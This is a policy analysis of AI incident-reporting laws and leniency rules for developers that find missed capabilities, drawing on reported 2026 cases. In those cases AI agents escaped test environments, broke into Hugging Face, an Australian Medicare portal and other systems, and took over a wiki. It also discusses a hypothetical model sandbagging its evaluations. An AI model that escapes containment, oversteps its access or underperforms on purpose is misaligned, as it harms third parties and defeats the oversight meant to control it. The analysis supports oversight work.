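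Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied this definition to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They concluded that OpenAI was arguably not obliged to report the incident. Every category except deception requires actual harm. The models may have deceived OpenAI, but the public facts don't show whether they tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought a materially increased catastrophic risk would be hardest to show, since the incident caused little financial damage and no injuries.

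A missed capability is further from the definition. In the worked example, the same model scored 5% on the cyber tasks in March and 30% in September because the developer stopped the March test too early. Nobody has been harmed, and the model deceived nobody. The September result may well show a much higher catastrophic risk than the developer had reported, but without deception that isn't enough to require a report. The developer would not have to report until somebody used the ability to cause harm on a catastrophic scale.

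The answer could be different if the model had deliberately underperformed in March. Hiding an ability from a test is plausibly a deceptive way to get around the developer's controls. A test of hacking skill isn't designed to elicit such deception, so the exception for evaluations wouldn't apply. The increase in risk would also be easier to show than in the Hugging Face case if the hidden ability was above a threshold. But the developer would need evidence that the model underperformed on purpose, and Arnold and Llerena note that deception is notoriously hard to define. If the developer found the deception only through a test designed to elicit it, the exception could remove the duty to report, while a developer that found it by chance would still have to report it.

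Even when an incident must be reported, the report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. For a missed capability, the state would also want to know why the first test failed and whether the developer had tested its other models the same way.

### How a missed capability can still be a violation

A developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so its liability depends on how it worded the framework. If the developer in the example promised to add safeguards to any model that *can* solve 20% of the tasks, it broke that promise from March to September, however carefully it had tested. If it instead promised safeguards for any model that *its evaluations show* can solve 20%, it complied with that promise until September. It would then be in breach only if it did not act on the new result, or if the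 framework also promised better testing than it carried out in March.

A well-advised developer will choose the second wording or something vaguer. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate compliance framework just before SB 53 took effect. The framework defines risk tiers but doesn't attach binding safeguards to them, and the company's more detailed commitments stayed in a voluntary policy. A missed capability could therefore break the voluntary policy without breaking the law.

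Detailed frameworks can also be disputed. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated "High" in cybersecurity. Critics argued that under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against misaligned behavior. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It admits it can't reliably measure that ability. Gallagher notes that no independent body settles such disputes before a release.

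The other possible violation is the developer's false public statement in March that its model was below the threshold. New York and Illinois, like California, exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, which protects a developer that missed the capability innocently but not one that was careless. Because the exemption covers only statements, a developer that tested with the best available methods could have a complete defense against a charge of misleading the public but still be liable for breaking an unconditional promise in its framework.

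A developer can avoid making a false statement by reporting only what it measured. "The model solved 5% of the tasks with 2 million tokens per attempt" remains true even if later tests get higher scores. Such a report is also more informative, because other experts can see how small the budget was. The statement would be misleading, however, if the developer already knew that scores were still rising when it stopped testing.

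The laws don't clearly require the developer to go back in September and correct the report it published in March. They require a new report only when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. The developer couldn't repeat the old claim in good faith, but it's unclear whether leaving the old report on its website counts as making a false statement. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires signatories to update their report if they have reason to think the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

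### No credit for reporting

In all three states, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and the laws don't mention self-reporting, cooperation or correction. A court might consider a violation less severe if the developer fixed it quickly. The attorneys general could also decline to sue, or publish a policy explaining when they would seek a smaller penalty, but developers currently have no promise of leniency.

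The laws keep incident reports out of public records, but they don't bar the state from using a report as evidence. In Illinois, developers send reports directly to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue over them. The New York office that receives reports must consider passing them on to the Attorney General. Pilots, by contrast, send their reports to NASA so that the FAA never sees their names.

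Leniency would make little difference at these penalty levels. In the earlier worked example, safeguards cost the developer $10 million and the chance of outside detection is 20%. If the developer reports the missed capability and the state waives the whole fine, it still pays $10 million for safeguards. If it keeps quiet and is caught, it pays for the safeguards plus New York's maximum fine for two violations, $4 million. The expected cost of keeping quiet is therefore 20% of $14 million, or $2.8 million. The penalty for concealment would have to exceed $40 million for reporting to be cheaper, even with a full waiver, and New York's Attorney General would need to prove at least 15 violations to obtain a penalty that large. Amendments to California's bill cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a California Legislature analysis.

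The chance of detection may also be lower than 20%. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so the person who ran the September test could probably go to the Attorney General if the developer was ignoring its framework.

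Audits in Illinois will also help, but mostly with developers that have already run further tests. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, and can see the documents needed to check this, so it might find a later test result that the developer had not disclosed. If the developer never ran the later test, the auditor has nothing to find unless the framework promised one. Arlen and Kraakman found the same problem with companies that investigate themselves.

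### Duties that reward a firm for assessing less

Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, the company benefits from doing fewer or less rigorous ones. The summaries of internal-use risk create this incentive. A developer must send the state a summary of "any" such assessment, so one that tests its internal models thoroughly has more to disclose than one that barely tests them.

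Commercial pressure can also discourage developers from acknowledging capabilities. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under a policy that would have forced a slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result.

Arnold and Llerena's main remedy is to set minimum requirements for assessments. If every developer must run a test of a given strength, none can reduce what it has to report by testing less. In the earlier model, this removes much of a developer's choice about whether to look, as the FAA did when it required large airlines to run safety management systems. But a minimum soon goes out of date, as small token budgets did in late 2025. According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball has argued that the technology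 is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. A minimum could instead require developers to match the elicitation that a serious attacker could carry out. That standard would rise by itself but would be harder to enforce.

Arnold and Llerena also recommend periodic reports. A developer that must report before each release has a reason to rush its tests, because every week of testing delays the product. They credit METR, among others, with the point that reports due on fixed dates remove this pressure. Fixed dates would also suit reports of missed capabilities, which can be discovered long after a release. But periodic reports work only with the minimum requirements, because otherwise a developer that has tested nothing since the last report can truthfully send an empty one.

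Arnold and Llerena would also widen what developers must report to include information that is unexpected, points to advanced capabilities in areas like biology and hacking, or reveals failures of safety or security. A capability above a threshold that earlier tests missed would usually qualify. To ease the burden on companies, they suggest confidentiality rules, a simple first notice with details later, and letting companies anonymize and combine their reports so that nobody is punished for "proactively uncovering issues". Anonymity would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots, who are far more numerous. Few companies have trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a regulator could often guess which one had written a report.

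New York could adopt some of this without new legislation, because the RAISE Act lets the state's new AI office consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. For example, the office could ask developers to correct published test results they later find to be wrong.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026 with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. It grew out of a June draft that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considered the best federal framework yet proposed. But Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft would do more harm than good as written because it would override too many state laws. The bill would still displace state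 rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopts part of Arnold and Llerena's remedy. The Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year. It would also set minimum requirements for the assessments that independent verification organizations, which would need a license from the department, carry out at the largest developers.

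The bill widens the definition of a critical safety incident so that stolen weights and loss of control no longer have to cause injury to count. A missed capability still wouldn't be an incident. However, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a further duty on large developers to report catastrophic risk arising from their models, including from internal use. This duty comes much closer to covering a missed capability because it depends on the risk and doesn't require an accident or a deceptive model.

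The penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day. Suppose the developer's breach began 180 days before it discovered the missed capability, and the government charges the maximum. The developer owes $180 million if it reports at once, or $545 million if it stays silent and is exposed a year later. If the chance of exposure is 20%, and the developer must spend the usual $10 million on safeguards once it reports or is exposed, silence costs $111 million on average and reporting costs $190 million. The developer would report if it expected doing so to reduce the penalty by more than about 44%.

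A daily penalty also gives a developer more reason to look for missed capabilities if the penalty accrues even while the developer is unaware of the breach. If, as before, a test costs $500,000 and has a one in ten chance of finding something, not looking costs $11.1 million and looking costs $19.5 million without a discount. A discount of about 47% is enough to make looking cheaper, compared with 93% in the original example, because the penalty grows while the developer remains unaware. This advantage disappears if the developer's framework promises safeguards only once its own tests show a danger. Trahan's summary mentions no reduction for self-reporting, though a short summary could leave one out.

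Under the bill, a verification organization would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. It couldn't use this defense if its own assessment was deficient. An organization would therefore have good reason to test thoroughly the first time. But if it later discovered that its own weak test had missed a capability, it could lose its license by reporting the mistake, so it would have the same reason to keep quiet as a developer.

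The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating a suspension order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million and up to 10 years in prison, according to the policy-tracking service PRIA.

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. The bill relies on independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and could be paid by the developers they assess, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that evaluators would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing an assessment if they found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An evaluator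 that found a missed capability wouldn't have to report it under this rule unless it posed such a risk.

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would never let the department set standards for them. Hashim quotes Bullock's prediction that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Such audits would probably use small token budgets and so miss capabilities that a better audit would catch. The government would need a federal court's approval to block a model. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override the three state laws. Hashim prefers the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment to the rival bill's, but mentions no reward in either bill for developers that report themselves.

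Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said Anthropic's draft bill didn't include everything the company wanted. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said some ideas, including those in chief executive Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become legal text.

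## What AI companies disclosed about themselves in 2026, and what followed

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their AI models had broken into other organizations' computer systems, mostly during tests of hacking ability. No authority had promised the companies leniency, and state law arguably didn't require them to report, so their conduct is some evidence of how developers behave without a promise of leniency.

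Nearly all of these disclosures concerned what a model did during a test, not an ability that an earlier test had missed. Developers would probably report missed capabilities less readily than they reported break-ins. A break-in has a victim who may notice it, while a missed capability may leave no trace outside the developer's own files. Most of the models involved in the break-ins were also running without the safeguards of the released product, so the company could report the incident and keep selling the product. A developer that reports a missed capability may have to add safeguards to a model already on sale, or withdraw it. The decision to look for problems is more comparable, because searching old test records for break-ins is much like retesting an old model.

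### Who spoke first in July

The AI platform Hugging Face made the first disclosure on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems earlier that week and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face didn't yet know which model had powered the agent, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

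The agent belonged to OpenAI, whose *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how a security alert on July 19 led the company to begin shutting down the tests. The next day its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face's announcement, and on July 21 OpenAI told both Hugging Face and the public. OpenAI disclosed quickly, but Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack, so OpenAI couldn't count on remaining unidentified. The chance of outside detection was probably above the roughly 35% at which the developer in the earlier worked example reports without a discount, so OpenAI probably didn't need one.

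OpenAI's first statement (OpenAI, 2026) left a lot out and called its findings preliminary. Within three days, outsiders were pressing for more. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quotes Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy center at Georgetown University, saying that OpenAI should share "far more details". On July 28, OpenAI added that its models had also got into four accounts on other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests. OpenAI published a full technical report on August 26. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, published an independent investigation the same day.

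The most damaging admission came from OpenAI in August. One of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. After an outage in early July, security staff made repairs and tests resumed, but the leaders handling the outage didn't realize how significant the earlier signs were. OpenAI now accepts that acting on those signs could have prevented the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

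Whether OpenAI reported promptly depends on whose knowledge counts. Under EPA's 21-day rule, the team's knowledge would have been enough, and OpenAI would have had until about mid-June to report that its agents were getting out of their test environment. A report then might have spared Hugging Face. Under the Antitrust Division's rule, which counts what the board and the lawyers know, OpenAI's July disclosure would probably be prompt. The same problem could arise with a missed capability if an engineer notices that a model's score is still climbing when the token budget runs out but never tells the people who report to the regulator.

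On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own hacking tests and stopped running new ones. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. It notified them on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. The two organizations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic could have tried to keep the incidents secret, with a fair chance of success, so this is the best example from 2026 of a developer that looked for incidents and reported them without a promise of leniency.

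The disclosure also served Anthropic's interests. In its post, Anthropic listed ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that it had found them through its own review and that they were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It later withdrew much of the second claim.

A few days later, on August 4, an outside evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute, reported another case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

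### One fault at a testing firm

Anthropic's incidents all happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that makes hacking exercises for AI developers. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test systems were connected to it. Anthropic writes that neither company knew this until Anthropic's review in July.

Other developers used Irregular's tests too. On September 18, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular then acknowledged that the breaches disclosed by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all part of the same issue, and that it had told the affected developers in late July (Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). These OpenAI breaches were separate from the one at Hugging Face. If Anthropic's account is right, one developer's search probably revealed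 the problem at three of its competitors.

From late July, several companies knew about the same fault, and each had reason to think that another might talk. Members of a cartel in that position race to confess. Anthropic published within days of notifying Irregular, but Google confirmed its part seven weeks later, when Bloomberg was already reporting on it. Google may have needed some of that time to investigate. But companies also got no reward for going first, and one that went last could expect less attention because the public had already heard similar stories about its rivals.

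The separate announcements also made the events harder to understand. Constantin points out that for months the press treated them as unrelated breakouts. Four laboratories losing control of four models would suggest that the models have alarming capabilities, whereas one badly configured test mostly points to a problem with a supplier. An authority that had received all the reports in July could have spotted the common cause much sooner. Missed capabilities could also have a common cause, since developers that rely on the same weak outside tests may all miss the same ability.

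### The Medicare portal

On June 19, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved both public and non-public files. Williams (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November:

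- **By August 12.** OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **September 10.** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address meant for tips from the public.
- **September 11.** The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **September 15.** They confirmed that the weakness was real.
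- **September 19.** The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also said the portal held non-sensitive statistics and the agent was not believed to have reached personal information. Three other government systems may have been affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026).

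OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the Medicare breach to tell the agency. In July it had taken one day. The obvious difference is that Hugging Face had already gone public in July, while nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known about the Medicare breach in August. More charitably, OpenAI was sorting through an enormous number of runs, the damage was small, and a company that wanted to hide the breach would not have emailed the agency at all. Still, emailing a public tip line is a poor way to tell a government that an AI agent has broken into one of its systems. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

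### Anthropic's second search

In its first search, Anthropic used AI agents to find the relevant records quickly, and they overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, which had agreed to investigate. The overlooked set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

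Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic reported in September that the search had found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had written that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had been reckless. To test this, its researchers edited the transcript of the Claude Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the setting was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it "should have avoided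 making such strong claims", and attributed them partly to its wish to disclose quickly.

A company that reports within a week will get some things wrong. Anthropic warned in its July post that its account might change, and the early version was still useful to the victims and to other developers. A law that punished mistakes in a first report would encourage companies to wait until they were sure. It would also encourage a developer that discovers a surprising test score to wait until it knew whether the score reflected a missed capability or a flaw in the new test.

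METR's involvement seems to have improved the search before METR had reviewed anything. Under the agreement, METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. This gave Anthropic good reason to check its files first.

### No admitted case of a missed capability

There seems to be no public case from 2026 of a developer raising a model's risk rating because its own earlier tests had found too little. In the closest case, Anthropic stated in a September assessment that its pre-release testing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and that it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic then built such a test and ran it on old and new models. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly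 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

This is very close to running a September test on a March model, and Anthropic published a result that reflected badly on its earlier testing. But those earlier tests had missed a tendency to behave recklessly, not a capability, and no legal duty depended on the result. Anthropic also had little choice but to investigate, because the incidents were already public.

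Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that its models' misalignment would cause serious harm, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to the recent incidents, not to better elicitation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. In the same risk report, Anthropic said it was less confident than before about how capable an unreleased model was, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Axios also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Assuming the worst before release is a good way to avoid missing a capability, but it is weak evidence about whether a developer would correct a rating it had already published.

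Developers probably miss capabilities more often than the lack of cases suggests, since test scores rise so much with larger token budgets. New models also replace old ones within months, so a developer that gets a higher score with a better test will usually get it on a newer model and can attribute the difference to progress. It would learn that it had missed something only by retesting the old model, which it has little commercial reason to do.

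### Questions from Brussels

Foo (2026) reported in Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the European Commission on their incidents by July 31. Two days later, the Commission gained the power to fine model developers. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was already adding 38 people to the AI Office and had opened a channel for whistleblowers.

OpenAI then filed a serious incident report about a different matter. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and filled it with their own messages, and the company's leaders had known for weeks before disclosing it publicly. The Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had the report, but wouldn't say when it had arrived or which provision it came under. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required the report, since nobody had died, critical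 infrastructure kept running, and taking over an abandoned wiki falls well short of serious harm to property.

Hennis thinks OpenAI filed partly because the EU's Code of Practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and partly because the company had just promised to disclose more. If so, a fairly weak assurance may have been enough to prompt a report of a borderline event. But this is only one report, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny. The filing resembles the reports pilots make to NASA to protect themselves from penalties, except that nobody had promised OpenAI anything in return.

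Both companies had also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the first requests had gone to the providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

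Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission's formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic might be delayed from that month to January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026)). It wants to know, among other things, whether the agents broke into any organizations based in the EU.

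The legal basis is disputed. The Act exempts research, the incidents happened during internal tests, and OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers them. The Commission could much more easily argue that the Act applies to a missed capability in a model already on sale.

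In July, Arnold and Llerena had warned that as long as reporting stays voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The reported investigations fit that prediction, since they would target the two companies that had briefed the Commission by July and not Google or Meta, whose breaches became public later. But the Hugging Face breach was more serious than a badly configured test, and it would have drawn the Commission's attention even if OpenAI had stayed silent. Anthropic's case is a better test because its breaches had the same cause as Google's, and it found them itself and went public seven weeks earlier. If the Commission investigates Anthropic and not Google, other developers may conclude that it's safer to wait.

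### Australia's response

The Australian government ordered a review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on November 10. One is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that covers misaligned behavior as well as hacking, and another concerns options for a "failure to prevent" offense (Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026)). The government didn't publish the review's findings. It also plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)), and new AI laws are due to start in 2027 (The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026)).

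A reporting deadline would have shortened the part of the delay that angered the Prime Minister. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within 72 hours of recording the breach, Services Australia would have heard by August 15, almost four weeks earlier. But the agency learned of the breach only because OpenAI had searched billions of old runs, which no Australian law seems to have required. A reporting duty with heavy penalties gives companies a reason to search their records less thoroughly.

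The proposed offense could instead encourage companies to search their old test records, depending on how the government drafts it. Australia's existing offense of failing to prevent foreign bribery gives a company a defense if it had adequate procedures. If the AI offense had a similar defense, and courts accepted regular searches of old test records as part of adequate procedures, searching would help a company defend itself.

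### Did scrutiny make companies search, or only confess?

Public scrutiny may have led companies to search their records and find things that nobody else knew about. Less flatteringly, they may have disclosed what was about to come out anyway. The dates offer some support for both explanations.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public learned | What outsiders knew beforehand |
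|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | July | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI | Hugging Face had announced the breach |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April onward | July 24 | July 30 | The two victims it reached had not noticed |
| Google's model at three companies | May | Late July | September 18 | Irregular had told Google |
| OpenAI's agent at the Medicare portal | June 19 | August 12 at the latest | September 24, from the Australian government | The agency had not noticed |

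The less flattering reading fits OpenAI's behavior fairly well. The company disclosed within a day when one victim had already gone public, but took at least four weeks to tell another that suspected nothing. Google's timing fits too. Anthropic's July disclosure fits much less well, because it came six days after the company found the incidents, with no sign that anyone else was about to reveal them.

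There is stronger evidence that scrutiny led the companies to search for incidents. Anthropic credits OpenAI's disclosure with prompting its first search, and it found the fourth incident while preparing files for METR. OpenAI's review of billions of runs uncovered the Medicare breach. These searches found at least four incidents that the victims they reached had apparently missed. The searches went well beyond what a company would do if it only wanted to get ahead of the news.

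In the earlier worked example, a developer without a discount never pays for new tests, however likely outside detection is. Concern for reputation could explain why these companies searched anyway. Suppose there is no fine, and a search costs $0.5 million and has a one in ten chance of revealing a problem that costs $10 million to fix. Searching then costs $1.5 million on average. If the chance of outside detection is 20%, searching is worthwhile only if outside exposure would do at least $65 million more damage than the company's own announcement. If the chance is 50%, the extra damage need only be $20 million. The Hugging Face breach probably raised the chance of outside detection for every developer that ran similar tests, because journalists, testing firms and possible victims now knew what to look for.

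The public record includes only companies that made disclosures. Outsiders could not distinguish a developer that searched in July, found a breach and kept quiet from one that never searched. Anthropic urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews, but nobody has published a list of those that did.

For a missed capability, the nearest equivalent of Hugging Face's announcement would be an outside evaluator showing that a particular model can do something its developer had reported it couldn't. General evidence doesn't seem to be enough. No developer is known to have corrected an earlier rating because of the UK AI Security Institute's results on token budgets. The institute didn't accuse any company in those results of getting its own rating wrong, so no company had to respond.

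## The precedents compared, and a leniency rule for missed capabilities

A regulator that wanted AI developers to correct their own ratings could borrow terms from the EPA, the Justice Department, the Antitrust Division or the aviation authorities. All four reward self-reporting, but the remaining penalty ranges from nothing to a large fine.

| | EPA Audit Policy | Justice Department's general policy | Antitrust leniency | Aviation (reports to NASA) |
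|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Organizations that EPA regulates | Companies | Companies and individuals, but only the first from each cartel | Any individual |
| Deadline | 21 days after anyone at the company had reason to suspect a violation | Reasonably promptly, or within 120 days of an employee's internal report | Promptly after the board or lawyers learn of the cartel | 10 days after the person knew or should have known |
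| What the authority forgives | All or 75% of the gravity part of the penalty | Prosecution, or 50% to 75% of the fine in a near miss | Criminal charges against the company and usually its employees | The fine or suspension |
| What the reporter still owes | The gain from the violation, and a correction within 60 days | The gain, compensation for victims and any reduced fine | Compensation for victims, who can also sue | Nothing, but the violation can stay on record |
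| Use limit | Only a promise not to request audit reports routinely | None in the published policy | None in the published policy | Yes, except for crimes and accidents |
| Main exclusions | Serious harm or danger, repeat violations, anything found through required monitoring | Misconduct the authorities already know of or the company had a duty to disclose, and serious or widespread offenses (a near miss may still be possible) | Leaders of the cartel and those who forced others into it | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, another violation in the past five years |

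The FAA's programs for companies are a closer precedent for AI developers than pilots' reports are. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) covers companies that hold approvals to design or build aircraft. Such a company may discover a fault in a design that the regulator has already approved, much as a developer may discover that the rating it reported was wrong. An earlier FAA circular promised companies a letter of correction instead of a fine, and the case stayed closed unless the company failed to complete the agreed fix.

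An AI regulator could also copy the Antitrust Division's marker procedure. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement* explains that a company can reserve its place in line before it has finished investigating. The company has to give its name, describe the general nature of what it found and identify the product concerned. No rival can take its place while it supplies the details. A developer with a surprising test score also needs time, because it may take weeks to establish whether the old model had the ability or the new test is faulty.

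### One missed capability under each program's terms

Suppose a developer reports that its model is below a threshold for cyberattack capability and releases it. Six months later, a planned retest shows that the model was above the threshold all along. The developer tells the regulator within a week and adds the missing safeguards. The model has hurt nobody. The regulator would normally charge a gravity penalty of €40 million and take back the €6 million that the developer gained by adding the safeguards late.

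The table shows what the developer would owe under each program's terms. The last two columns apply the earlier model of the decisions to look and to report, with the same figures in euros. Safeguards cost €10 million, and new tests cost €0.5 million and have a one in ten chance of finding something. A developer that hides what it knows pays three times the gravity penalty if an outsider exposes it. Each percentage is the chance of outside detection above which reporting is cheaper than hiding, or looking is cheaper than not looking.

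| Terms | Gravity penalty | Gain repaid | Total | Reporting is cheaper above | Looking is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leniency | €40M | €6M | €46M | 41% | Never |
| EPA, systematic discovery | €0 | €6M | €6M | 12% | 38% |
| EPA, chance discovery | €10M | €6M | €16M | 19% | Not applicable |
| Justice Department, near miss | €10M–€20M | €6M | €16M–€26M | 19%–26% | 55%–73% |
| Aviation | €0 | €0 | €0, with the violation recorded | 7% | 27% |

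A planned retest would probably count as systematic discovery, so the developer would owe €6 million under EPA's terms. If an engineer had found the result by chance while working on another model, the developer would owe €16 million. The €10 million difference is twenty times the cost of the tests, but the developer saves it only if there is a missed capability to find.

The Justice Department's near-miss terms apply because AI law may already have required the developer to notify. National Law Review's *The DOJ's New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) quotes the department's definition of a voluntary disclosure, which requires that the company had "no preexisting obligation to disclose". The range in the table rests on two assumptions. First, it applies the department's discount to a civil penalty, although the department takes that discount off the bottom of the range in the federal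 sentencing guidelines. Second, it includes repayment of the €6 million gain. The policy mentions repayment only for companies that the department declines to prosecute, but Extreme Networks, which got the first near-miss agreement, forfeited money on top of its fine.

The developer in the example reported the ability only a week after learning of it. If it had known since release, six months would be close to the limit. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) reports that a department official said in 2023 that most companies disclosing within about six months had been found timely. It puts Albemarle's delay at about nine months from when the company obtained evidence of bribery, which was too long.

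Under aviation's terms, the regulator would waive the whole penalty but could record the violation. The developer would be on time if the 10-day limit ran from the retest, as the FAA's current circular would allow. If it ran from the event, as NASA describes the limit, a report six months after release would be months late.

The table leaves out antitrust terms because they make little sense for one developer acting alone. The developer would automatically be the first to report and pay no fine, and there would be no victims for it to compensate.

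If the chance of outside detection is 20%, as in the earlier example, a developer that already knows about the ability would report it on any of these terms except the harsher near-miss ones. But none of the terms would lead a developer to test for an ability it doesn't know about. Even on aviation terms, the expected cost is €1.5 million with testing and €1.1 million without. With a penalty of this size, even full forgiveness would save the developer less, on average, than it would spend on the tests and the safeguards that might follow.

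### When the law already requires the test

EPA does not reduce penalties for violations found through legally required monitoring. This does limited harm in environmental law, where most compulsory monitoring covers particular emissions, but the same rule in AI law could exclude most discoveries from leniency. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise to reassess a model when better testing methods cast doubt on the old result, and a regulator could well treat a retest under that promise as compulsory. A developer that kept the promise and found a missed capability would then owe €46 million, compared with €16 million for one that ignored the promise and found the same capability by accident.

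The Justice Department's condition depends on whether a company already had a duty to disclose, whatever led to the discovery. A developer that won an exemption from the EU's stricter duties must notify the Commission again if the exemption rested on incorrect information, so its report could never be fully voluntary. The condition could also penalize a developer for promising to disclose. Andrews and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which kinds of misconduct they would disclose. If a developer wrote that decision into its safety framework, California's law would require it to follow the framework, so it would have a preexisting obligation to disclose.

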